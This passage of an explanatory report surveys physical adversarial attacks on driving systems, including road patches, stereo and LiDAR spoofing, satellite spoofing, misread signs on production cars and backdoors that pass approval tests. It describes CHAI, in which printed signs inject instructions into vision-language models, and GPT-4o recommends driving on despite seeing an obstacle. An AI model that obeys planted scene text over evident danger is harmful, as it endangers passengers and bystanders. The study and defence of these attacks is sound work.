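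Driving systems failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. An existing attack, a pattern printed on a T-shirt, led to a simulated collision in about 47 per cent of runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. The comparison includes no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

### A dirty patch of road

Lane keeping is harder to attack with a single camera frame than sign reading, because a car can turn its wheels only at a limited speed. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; published at a security conference in 2021) uses a limit of 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. At that limit, one bad frame can turn the wheels by at most 1.25 degrees before the next arrives, which moves a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

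The attack has to keep working over many frames to push the car out of its lane, and the view in each frame depends on how far the car has already drifted. Sato and colleagues therefore used a model of the car's motion to predict its path, redrew each recorded camera image from the predicted position, and optimised one pattern for the whole sequence. The pattern looks like dirt on a road repair and leaves the painted lane lines visible.

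The attack on OpenPilot counted as successful if it moved the car out of its lane in under 2.5 seconds, the researchers' figure for an average driver's reaction time. On a motorway, leaving the lane took 0.735 metres of sideways movement. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5 per cent of the time and took no more than 0.903 seconds on average. It worked less well with shorter patches, succeeding 100 per cent of the time at 36 metres but 66 per cent at 12. A version optimised for single frames, without a model of the car's motion, succeeded 50 per cent of the time at 36 metres and never at 12.

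Sato and colleagues tested the remaining steps separately. They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's camera device. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the predicted 23.4 degrees. Without it, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The patch also worked under 12 lighting conditions and from 45 viewpoints. The brightest condition matched an overcast midday, which is many times dimmer than direct sunlight. The camera stood still for each measurement, so motion blur was unlikely to affect the results.

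A driving simulator added the movement missing from the miniature road test. With a patch 70 metres long, the simulated car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run. The tests used two roads, with 18 starting positions on each road and ten runs from each position.

In the last step, the researchers installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h) past cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed the lane detector's errors from the simulation directly into the software, with no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lane lines and in none of the ten without. Together, these tests make a real attack plausible, but no full-size car drove over a printed patch, and a mismatch between the steps could have gone unnoticed.

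The Camry's other safety features did not prevent the collisions. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector that the attack had fooled. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set the brake to act only when a crash was almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so the brake might have responded better to a lorry.

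### Stripes and stereo cameras

A repeating pattern can mislead a driving system about distance even if it has two cameras. Stereo cameras photograph a scene from two positions at once and calculate distance from how far each point shifts between the pictures. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a point 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. The software finds this shift by matching the point in one picture with the same point in the other. If the object has stripes that repeat every five pixels, a shift of 15 or 25 pixels matches just as well as 20, so the object could appear to be 20 or 12 metres away.

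In September 2026, the University of Florida announced tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a driving system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team ran the tests in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a closed facility, and found the same weakness in conventional matching algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so it does not show how reliably the effect occurs.

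Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. More training images may not fix it, because the two pictures contain several equally good matches. The team instead changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches.

Researchers had exploited this weakness before the announcement, which calls it "previously overlooked". *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures that fooled stereo models digitally worked poorly as physical patches, but worked much better when regular gaps were added to form stripes. Its patches also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

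*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) ran a related test using a ground robot with cameras 1.8 metres up, about the height of those on an SUV. The robot drove towards printed patches, stopped 2 metres away and recorded about 144 pairs of pictures per test. It had no laser scanner to measure the true distance, so the study estimated the correct shift between the two pictures in each pair from the pictures themselves, which makes its error figures less certain.

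The attack can also cover an entire object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) wraps the target in a camouflage texture meant to make its estimated depth blend into the background. The paper reports that the attack caused missed obstacles and faulty route planning in a complete driving system. Missing an obstacle is usually more dangerous than braking for a nearby one that isn't there, although hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision.

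A second camera gives no protection if the software needs accurate images from both. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense camera changed the depth estimate even though the other lens was clean. Stereo matching can't check one camera's distance estimate against the other's, because neither picture gives a distance by itself.

### LiDAR and the fusion of different sensors

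A LiDAR sensor measures distance independently of the camera by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The echo from an object 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 15 metres. Enough such points in the right arrangement can look like a vehicle. An attacker can also mislead LiDAR with physical objects alone. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which detection models misclassified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles.

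Combining LiDAR with a camera should expose many of these attacks. A sticker does not change how long a LiDAR pulse takes to return, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR does not add a car to the camera's image. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' simulated tests, in which the combined detector failed completely only when they attacked both sensors.

An attacker can get round this protection by making the false LiDAR points match a real object in the camera image. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which places false points in the wedge of space behind an object's outline in the image. Because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly, false points anywhere in this wedge may seem to belong to the object. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three LiDAR-only detectors and five models that combine LiDAR with a camera.

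Some systems check that the LiDAR and camera agree by drawing the LiDAR's box for an object onto the camera image and requiring enough overlap with the camera's box. Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and the false points make a car of the same size appear at 16 metres. The false car's box is 1.25 times as wide and as tall, so if both boxes have the same centre, the overlap is 64 per cent of their combined area. A check that requires 50 per cent accepts it. If the false car were at 10 metres, the overlap would be 25 per cent and the check would reject it. The check limits how far the attacker can move the car but doesn't prevent the attack, and a shift of four metres can be enough to make a following car brake.

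A single object can also attack several sensors at once. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects designed to interfere with LiDAR, cameras and radar together got past the checks between them. Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack combining an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points to create a phantom object. They say the results prove a practical threat, but a digital simulation cannot show whether anyone could keep two beams on a moving car's sensors.

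The best figures on when sensor fusion protects a car come from positioning, where the software adjusts how much it relies on each sensor. Chen's *Cyber-Attacks against AI Stack in Autonomous Driving & Intelligent Transportation* presents a 2020 study of Apollo's positioning software, which combines satellite signals, LiDAR and motion sensors. The attacker follows the car and transmits false satellite signals. The researchers divided recorded drives into short periods and searched each period for the largest sideways position error that false signals could cause.

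In 76 per cent of the periods, the error stayed below 0.895 metres, the distance at which the car would leave a local road. In 13 per cent, it reached at least 2.855 metres, enough to put the car into oncoming traffic even on a highway. These failures mostly occurred when the software had little confidence in its current position and in the LiDAR.

A simplified example shows why the software's confidence in each sensor matters. If the software averages a LiDAR position and a satellite position, it can weight each by the inverse square of its expected error. With expected errors of 5 centimetres for LiDAR and 50 for satellite positioning, the satellite position gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and a false shift of 2 metres in it moves the average by 2 centimetres. If the expected LiDAR error rises to 1 metre, the satellite position gets 80 per cent of the weight, and the same false shift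 moves the average by 1.6 metres. In the real software the error can then grow further, because the accurate LiDAR position now disagrees with the fused position and the software treats it as an outlier.

The attacker cannot see when this will happen, but can watch how the car responds to small false shifts and then increase them. When the attacker had at least two minutes, the attack succeeded in 98.6 per cent of attempts to push the car off the road and 95.9 per cent of attempts to push it into oncoming traffic. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds. The researchers used recorded sensor data for these results and demonstrated the attack in a simulator, so they did not test whether someone could follow a car closely enough to do this in traffic.

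### A sign that the car obeys

All of these attacks make a car misjudge its surroundings. A vision-language model, like those in the reflection experiment, can also be attacked with text in the scene, which it may treat as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs to exploit this. They assume an attacker who has only black-box access to the model but knows the instructions the developer has given it.

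The attack searches for a sign's wording and appearance together. A language model proposes phrases, and an optimiser varies features such as the sign's colours, lettering and position, keeping the settings that most often produce the answer the attacker wants. The search uses many pictures of a scene, as expectation over transformation does. In a drone-landing test, signs optimised for single images worked on 84 per cent of those images but 48 per cent of new ones. A sign optimised for many images worked on 73 per cent of those images and 71 per cent of new ones.

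The most quoted result for driving is an 81.8 per cent success rate on DriveLM, here a system that asks a model a chain of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. The paper does report that figure, but only for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for still images, with no moving vehicle, real or simulated. For new road images and a small robot car, the table gives the share of images in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL is a smaller model with openly available weights. Both it and GPT-4o date from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

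| Test | Model | No attack | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new still images | GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| DriveLM, new still images | InternVL | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.28% | 92.50% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.40% | 42.14% |

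With the sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for 51 per cent of the DriveLM images. This overstates the sign's effect, because the model gave that answer for a third of the images even without the sign. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable, which Burbano and colleagues think is because it reads text better.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. In another DriveLM test with GPT-4o, where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 84 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a passer-by might not understand what the sign was for.

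For the robot car, Burbano and colleagues put a second robot in its path as an obstacle, printed the signs and photographed the scene with the car's camera in different light and from different positions. They counted an attack as successful when the model answered that the car should proceed, and did not count collisions. The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, goes beyond the experiment, which did not involve a self-driving car on a road.

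Only the drone test used a complete control loop, in which each decision changes what the camera sees next. In a flight simulator, without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When a sign reading "Safe to land" was placed on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs. The sign stayed readable as the drone's height and viewing angle changed, so seeing it in many frames did not help the drone.

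The robot car's model also detected the obstacle. In one case, GPT-4o's output described the other robot and included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then recommended moving forward because the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". A second camera or a LiDAR would only have confirmed that the obstacle was there. It could prevent the crash only if connected to a separate brake that the model could not override, and Burbano and colleagues did not test such a brake.

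## Tests on driver assistance in production cars

Researchers who attack a production car can usually see only the dashboard icons and what the car does, whereas with open-source driving software they can read the code, record every output and repeat a failed attempt with different settings. Because the maker does not publish the model, an attacker normally has to compute a pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the car. The sign reader may also work alongside a map, a tracker and the cruise control, any of which can correct an error or pass it on, and the maker may have added safeguards that outsiders don't know about.

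A successful attack on a production car is better evidence of danger than a successful attack on a public model, but only for the hardware and software in that car. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a different pattern might have worked. Testing is slow, since someone has to drive past an altered sign for each trial, and most studies cover few cars.

### The first demonstrations

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. It reported that altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

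*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes another early test, which concerned steering. Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The team had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer and used this access to study how the software found lanes. Someone repeating the lane attack on another car would not need to break into that car's computer.

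The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around a real line removed it from the car's display, but even the least obvious version was so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would notice. The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. Creating a false line was much easier. The car detected a few small stickers at a junction as the continuation of its lane and, with automatic steering on, drove into the oncoming lane. In this test, the car steered by its camera's lane detection alone and did not check whether the lane led into oncoming traffic. The team did not report how many attempts it made.

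Tencent Keen Security Lab also switched on the car's wipers by showing a computed pattern on a television in front of the windscreen. In a third demonstration, the team steered the car with a gamepad through a conventional break-in to the car's computer, which did not exploit a weakness in a learned model. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main flaw used in the break-in.

The security company McAfee spent 18 months attacking systems that read road signs. Its main targets were a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which used Tesla's first Autopilot hardware and a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The researchers designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier and found that the stickers also fooled the cars. They then removed stickers one by one and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough to make the camera system read 35 mph as 85 mph, so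 the attack did not need a computed pattern.

The driver could set the cruise control to the detected limit by tapping a lever twice, so the wrong reading affected the car's speed. The car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked at about 50 mph, according to The Register (2020). A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the moving car did not misread the sign every time, but that the cruise control adopted the wrong speed whenever the car misread it.

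McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The attack did not appear to work, though McAfee described this testing as very limited. Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to change the older cars.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), used projected and displayed images instead of stickers. They tested a Tesla Model X with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and 3, and the Mobileye 630, a unit that warns the driver. Both systems treated flat images as real objects, even when they appeared only briefly. In one demonstration, a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of an advertising screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

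An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* reported that such images could make a car brake, steer towards oncoming traffic or notify the driver of a false sign. *Signs from above*, from Cyber@BGU, the security centre at Ben-Gurion University, describes a drone projecting a speed-limit sign onto a building as a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 Pro drove past. The displayed limit jumped from 30 to 90 km/h, but the car did not accelerate because the Mobileye unit cannot control its speed.

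### A measurement across four car models

The early demonstrations could not show how common the weakness was, because each covered only one or two makers' systems. In 2025, Ningfei Wang, Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues, who had earlier run the simulated stop-sign tests with redesigned stickers, published what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial sign readers. They tested four car models and estimated that these covered at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid exposing particular makers, they listed five models, including one they had not tested.

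The researchers tried three published attacks: RP₂ (black and white stickers, 2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Some attacks were meant to hide a real sign, and others to make the car detect a sign that was not there. All tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 p.m.

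An attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against certain sign-reading functions, so an attack from the academic literature can work reliably on a car whose machine-learning model the attacker has never seen. But these successes did not extend to all the cars or to both types of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than in earlier tests on research models.

An attacker who put one of these patterns beside a road would therefore probably fail to fool most passing cars. Someone who owned the same model as the target could do better by testing several patterns on their own car and keeping one that worked. The low overall rate applies only to these three attacks, and a newer one might transfer better.

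### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang's group found that the low success rate may be partly due to a common feature of commercial sign readers, which they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps it in memory until the sign no longer matters, for example because the car has passed it. This helps in ordinary driving when, say, a lorry blocks the camera's view of a stop sign just before the junction. It also means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign must do so for nearly the whole approach.

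Suppose a sign reader processes 20 independent images of a sign and stores the sign after a single detection. If an attack has probability *p* of working on each image, it hides a real sign only by working on all 20, which has probability *p*²⁰. An attack that creates a false sign has to work on at least one image, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

| Chance of success on each look | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
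|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0% | 64% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

An attack that hides a sign in nine out of ten detection attempts would usually fail here, while a false sign that the detector recognises in only one attempt in 20 would usually succeed.

Real systems may require more detections before they store a sign. If this reader required three detections in a row, an attack that worked on half the looks would hide a real sign 21 per cent of the time and create a false one 79 per cent of the time. In practice the looks are not fully independent, as with the tracker described earlier, so the detector gets fewer independent chances to find a sign, which helps an attacker trying to hide one.

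Wang's group calculated that the success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. They also found that the usual measures, which ignore memory, can be off by about 50 points when used to predict what the whole sign reader will do.

Their earlier simulation may have been too favourable to the attacker, because the simulated car's tracker dropped the sign after a run of missed detections. A car that stored the sign after one or two detections might have stopped. Storing the sign in this way may have helped the attack that showed a stop sign on an advertising screen for half a second, although a car that brakes immediately does not need to store the sign for long.

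### DiffSign, a false sign disguised as street art

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focused on false signs. Its method, DiffSign, uses an AI image generator to produce a picture that a sign-recognition system mistakes for a sign of the attacker's choice, but most people do not. The picture might show a ghost or a panda and resemble graffiti or an advertisement. An attacker could put it on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real road sign.

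The method exploits a difference between how people and detectors recognise signs. People rely heavily on the word "STOP". When Ma and colleagues left the word out of generated pictures, people identified only 19 per cent of the pictures as stop signs, while the detector identified 82 per cent. With the sign's shape left out instead, people identified 35 per cent and the detector 62 per cent.

In a November 2025 paper, the team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and tested them on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. One car did not support stop signs, so the team mainly tested a false 5 km/h limit, and it tried a false "Children Crossing" sign on the other car. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. In each scenario, the team drove past the poster ten times while someone in the back seat watched the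 car's displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear.

The false sign appeared on the display in 97 per cent of runs. With ten runs per scenario, that probably means one failure in 30 or 40 runs. Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. An attack that works 80 per cent of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine. More runs under the same conditions would have made the estimate more precise, but they would not have shown whether the attack works in rain or on a third brand. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two types of sign may not represent other systems.

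This result is consistent with the low overall rate that Wang's group found. DiffSign only has to create a false sign, while the earlier measurement also included attempts to hide real ones. The two studies used different signs and attacks, and probably different cars. DiffSign may also be a better attack, since it transferred to other public detectors much more successfully than SIB did.

Ma and colleagues used a separate camera and a public detector, YOLO v5, to test the attack in other weather and lighting. The detector mistook the poster for a stop sign in 85.4 per cent of images in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. It mistook the false speed limit for a real one in more than 96 per cent of images in each condition. They argue that, because of memory, the stop sign attack would succeed 100 per cent of the time against a complete sign reader, even at night.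 This is plausible, since in the example above an attack that works on half the looks nearly always creates a false sign. However, they did not test the production cars at night.

In the DiffSign tests on two production cars, a run counted as a success if the sign appeared on a display. Whether either car would brake or slow down was not tested. In a separate simulation, the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the false signs from earlier attacks. The detector could recognise DiffSign's sign from up to 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for SIB's, so the simulated car had more time to react.

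The disguise is only partly convincing. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. But only 41 per cent thought they might see such a picture in daily life. Many drivers might therefore find the poster strange, though they might not connect it with a wrong speed limit on the dashboard.

Existing filters for adversarial patches did little to protect the public detector. With one filter, NAPGuard, the attack still succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Another, NutNet, reduced this to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of real signs, which would make it useless in a car.

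### False displays, speed changes and steering errors

A misread sign on a display does harm only if the driver acts on it. In the Renault and in the two cars tested with DiffSign, the driver could look at the road and ignore the display. In the McAfee test, the wrong limit also affected the car's speed, because the driver had told the cruise control to adopt it. In the Tencent test, the error changed the car's direction without any action by the driver, who had to notice the movement and correct it.

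Speed assistance in the European Union falls between a display and automatic control. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system determines the speed limit from a camera, a map or both. When the car exceeds that limit, it may warn the driver with sound or vibration, push back against the accelerator pedal, or gently reduce the car's speed. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder and can switch it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts.

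Suppose a car is travelling at the speed limit of 80 km/h. If an attacker makes the camera read 5 km/h, the system may sound a warning or reduce power until the driver overrides it. This would be annoying, and an unexpected loss of speed could be dangerous in dense traffic. If the camera reads 130 km/h, speed assistance does not accelerate the car, but it no longer warns the driver if they speed up to 90. The danger is greater if the same reading also sets the cruise control.

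A map can expose either error, but it is sometimes out of date, because roadworks and electronic signs change speed limits before the map is updated. Rejecting every camera reading that disagrees with the map would therefore discard some correct readings, but always using the camera's reading would let the attack succeed. An attacker has a better chance with a believable limit, such as 60 km/h on an 80 km/h road, than with 5 km/h on a motorway.

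### The driver as a safeguard

Tesla said that the Tencent lane attack was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be ready to do so, according to the reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab. However, the test did not measure how quickly an unsuspecting driver would react. The driver in the McAfee test also knew that the car was about to accelerate.

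The time a driver has to correct an error depends on the error. The dirty road patch described earlier pushed a simulated car out of its lane well within the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for a driver to react. An unwanted acceleration gives the driver more time. At 2 metres per second squared, a car gains about 11 mph (18 km/h) in 2.5 seconds, so one that started at 35 mph would be doing about 46 mph when the driver braked.

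Sudden braking is harder to correct because it also involves the driver behind. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared slows by 54 km/h in 2.5 seconds. The supervising driver can press the accelerator, but a car following closely may already have hit theirs by then.

Most research on how fast drivers take over concerns cars that alert the driver to do so. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found an average response of about three seconds after such an alert. A car that has misread a sign or a lane line usually gives no alert, because its software has not detected a problem. The driver must first notice the error, which may take longer than responding to an alert.

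Drivers may fail to correct a car's errors even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The car eventually failed to avoid an obstacle, and 28 per cent of the participants crashed into it even though they were looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Many apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The experiment involved no attack and an unusually reliable car, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks would cause crashes, but it suggests that drivers may become worse at correcting rare errors as the assistance becomes more reliable.

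Drivers can more easily catch a wrong speed limit, because they can compare the display with the sign and the surrounding traffic. Few would believe a limit of 5 km/h on a motorway. But a driver who missed the real sign in an unfamiliar town might well believe a display that showed 50 instead of 30.

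## Testing before release, defences and approval rules

Before a carmaker releases a model that reads road signs, engineers measure its accuracy on photographs kept out of training. The photographs resemble the images the model will process on the road, so the result is a good guide to ordinary errors but a much poorer one to attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs that almost never occur by chance.

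### Backdoors that pass the test

If the trigger for a backdoored sign reader appears by accident in one photograph in a million, a test set of 12,630 photographs, the size of GTSRB's, has about a 1.3 per cent chance of containing it. Even if it did, the tester would see only one extra error and have little reason to investigate it.

A tester who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger or study the model's internals. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any such search that finishes in a reasonable time. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a classifier, as in *BadNets*. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

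One of their constructions uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone check that an update comes from the phone's maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce one. The dishonest firm adds a signature check to a finished model. The check treats some fine detail of the input, such as the last binary digit of each pixel value, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the firm's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives its usual one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even an investigator who recovered several images with valid signatures could not make a new one.

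This proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in practice, and it covers only testers who submit inputs and read the answers. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the signature check. A second construction withstands inspection even by a tester who has the model's full description and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves before fitting a linear classifier, and the other is networks with one hidden layer. In both cases, the firm follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible for other training methods,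 including those behind modern sign readers.

The signature construction would also be hard to use on a road, because it depends on exact digits in its input and a moving camera never records a sticker with the same last digits twice. An attacker would probably have to insert images directly into the car's computer.

Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest firm could supply a similar-looking one in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish the two. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider remedies that do not rely on detection. The customer could demand proof that the firm ran an agreed training program with random numbers from a trusted source, but this is much harder if the customer also depends on the firm's expertise. Retraining the model briefly may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive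 it. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the trigger is, but an attacker who knows about the noise can choose a larger trigger.

An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a training program can learn a trigger from mislabelled examples, it can learn the same trigger again for a defender. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple. When the secret was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The proof excludes attackers who tune the poisoned inputs themselves or tamper with the model directly, so it does not contradict Goldwasser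 and colleagues. The result offers little help before release, when the tester has no examples of the trigger, but would be more useful to an investigator after an attack.

### Altered tests and tuning to the test

Someone may be able to get a failing model approved by changing the test. Suppose an approval standard requires 98 per cent accuracy and a model misclassifies 30 of 1,000 photographs. An insider who deletes 11 of those 30 raises the accuracy from 97 to 98.1 per cent, and the model passes. If the test photographs come from a poisoned collection, as described earlier, nobody needs to delete any to distort the result.

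With reinforcement learning, whoever writes the scenarios has similar power. The backdoored car in *Stop-and-Go* would pass testing in a simulator where nobody brakes at close range.

The motor industry has a history of manipulated approval tests, though the best-known cases involved neither machine learning nor outside attackers. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2023, the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu admitted modifying the door linings of cars used in side-impact tests. These cases are evidence that a maker can have the motive and opportunity to deceive a test, but they don't show how hard it would be to corrupt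 the tests of a machine-learning system without the maker's knowledge.

Engineers can also tune a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a sign reader on the same 1,000 photographs, and every version has a true accuracy of 97 per cent. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 98.3 per cent by chance alone. Real versions of one model share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the best score would still overstate that version's accuracy. A final test on new photographs would remove this bias.

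### Defences tested against a fixed attack

Developers often test a defence with standard attacks, and some defences pass only because they interfere with the attacker's calculations.

The linear example above shows how this can happen. In it, moving each of 1,000 inputs by 0.1 lowered the model's score enough to hide a stop sign. Suppose the developer now rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 first. A tiny change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient sign step has no direction to follow. The defence looks perfect against this attack. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then move each input by 0.1. Each rounded input also moves by 0.1, and the score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, as it did without the defence.

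*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was said to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven depended on gradients that were hidden from attackers or useless to them. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

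Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, but many did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though all thirteen had undergone some attempt at an adaptive test. No single strategy would have worked against them all. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be carefully tailored to its target.

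Developers had begun to use a checklist of five symptoms of obfuscated gradients and to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the five symptoms do not cover every case.

Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against malicious instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Filters may also fail to stop printed signs like those in the robot-car experiment, which likewise give instructions to a language model.

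Transport research has the same weakness. In the forecasting experiments, for example, training against attacks of limited size gave hardly any protection against an imitation jam. VetTraffic, the detector from the same study, is an exception, because its developer also tested it against an adaptive attacker. Even so, a developer who fails to break their own defence may have stopped too early, and an outsider has more reason to keep trying.

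### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training, introduced in the theory above, trains a model on attacks computed against it. With *w* standing for the parameters of the model *f*, the developer solves

minimise, over *w*, the average of { maximum over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) }, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

The inner maximum is the evasion problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so the developer uses the most harmful change that a few gradient steps can find. A stronger attack may later find a more harmful one. The formula also gives no protection against changes outside the limit, which include most stickers.

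Suppose a model that reads signs can rely on either a faint texture or the sign's shape. The texture gives the right answer for 99 per cent of ordinary signs, but an attacker can always reverse it. The shape gives the right answer for 90 per cent, and an attacker can't change it. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the texture, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the shape and is therefore nine percentage points less accurate on ordinary signs. If attackers alter fewer than one sign in eleven, the adversarially trained model makes more mistakes overall. It may still be safer, because an attacker will pick the mistakes that do the most harm.

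Real networks show a similar trade-off. In the 2017 paper that popularised the formula, a network's accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

Defences for transport models vary widely in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training barely changed the ordinary accuracy of the traffic-forecasting models in the Bay Area study, but the more effective of the two filters in the DiffSign experiments made the detector miss nearly all real signs. A single robustness figure is therefore of little use to a buyer, who also needs to know how well the model performs when it is not under attack and which attacks the developer tried.

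### Guarantees against patches

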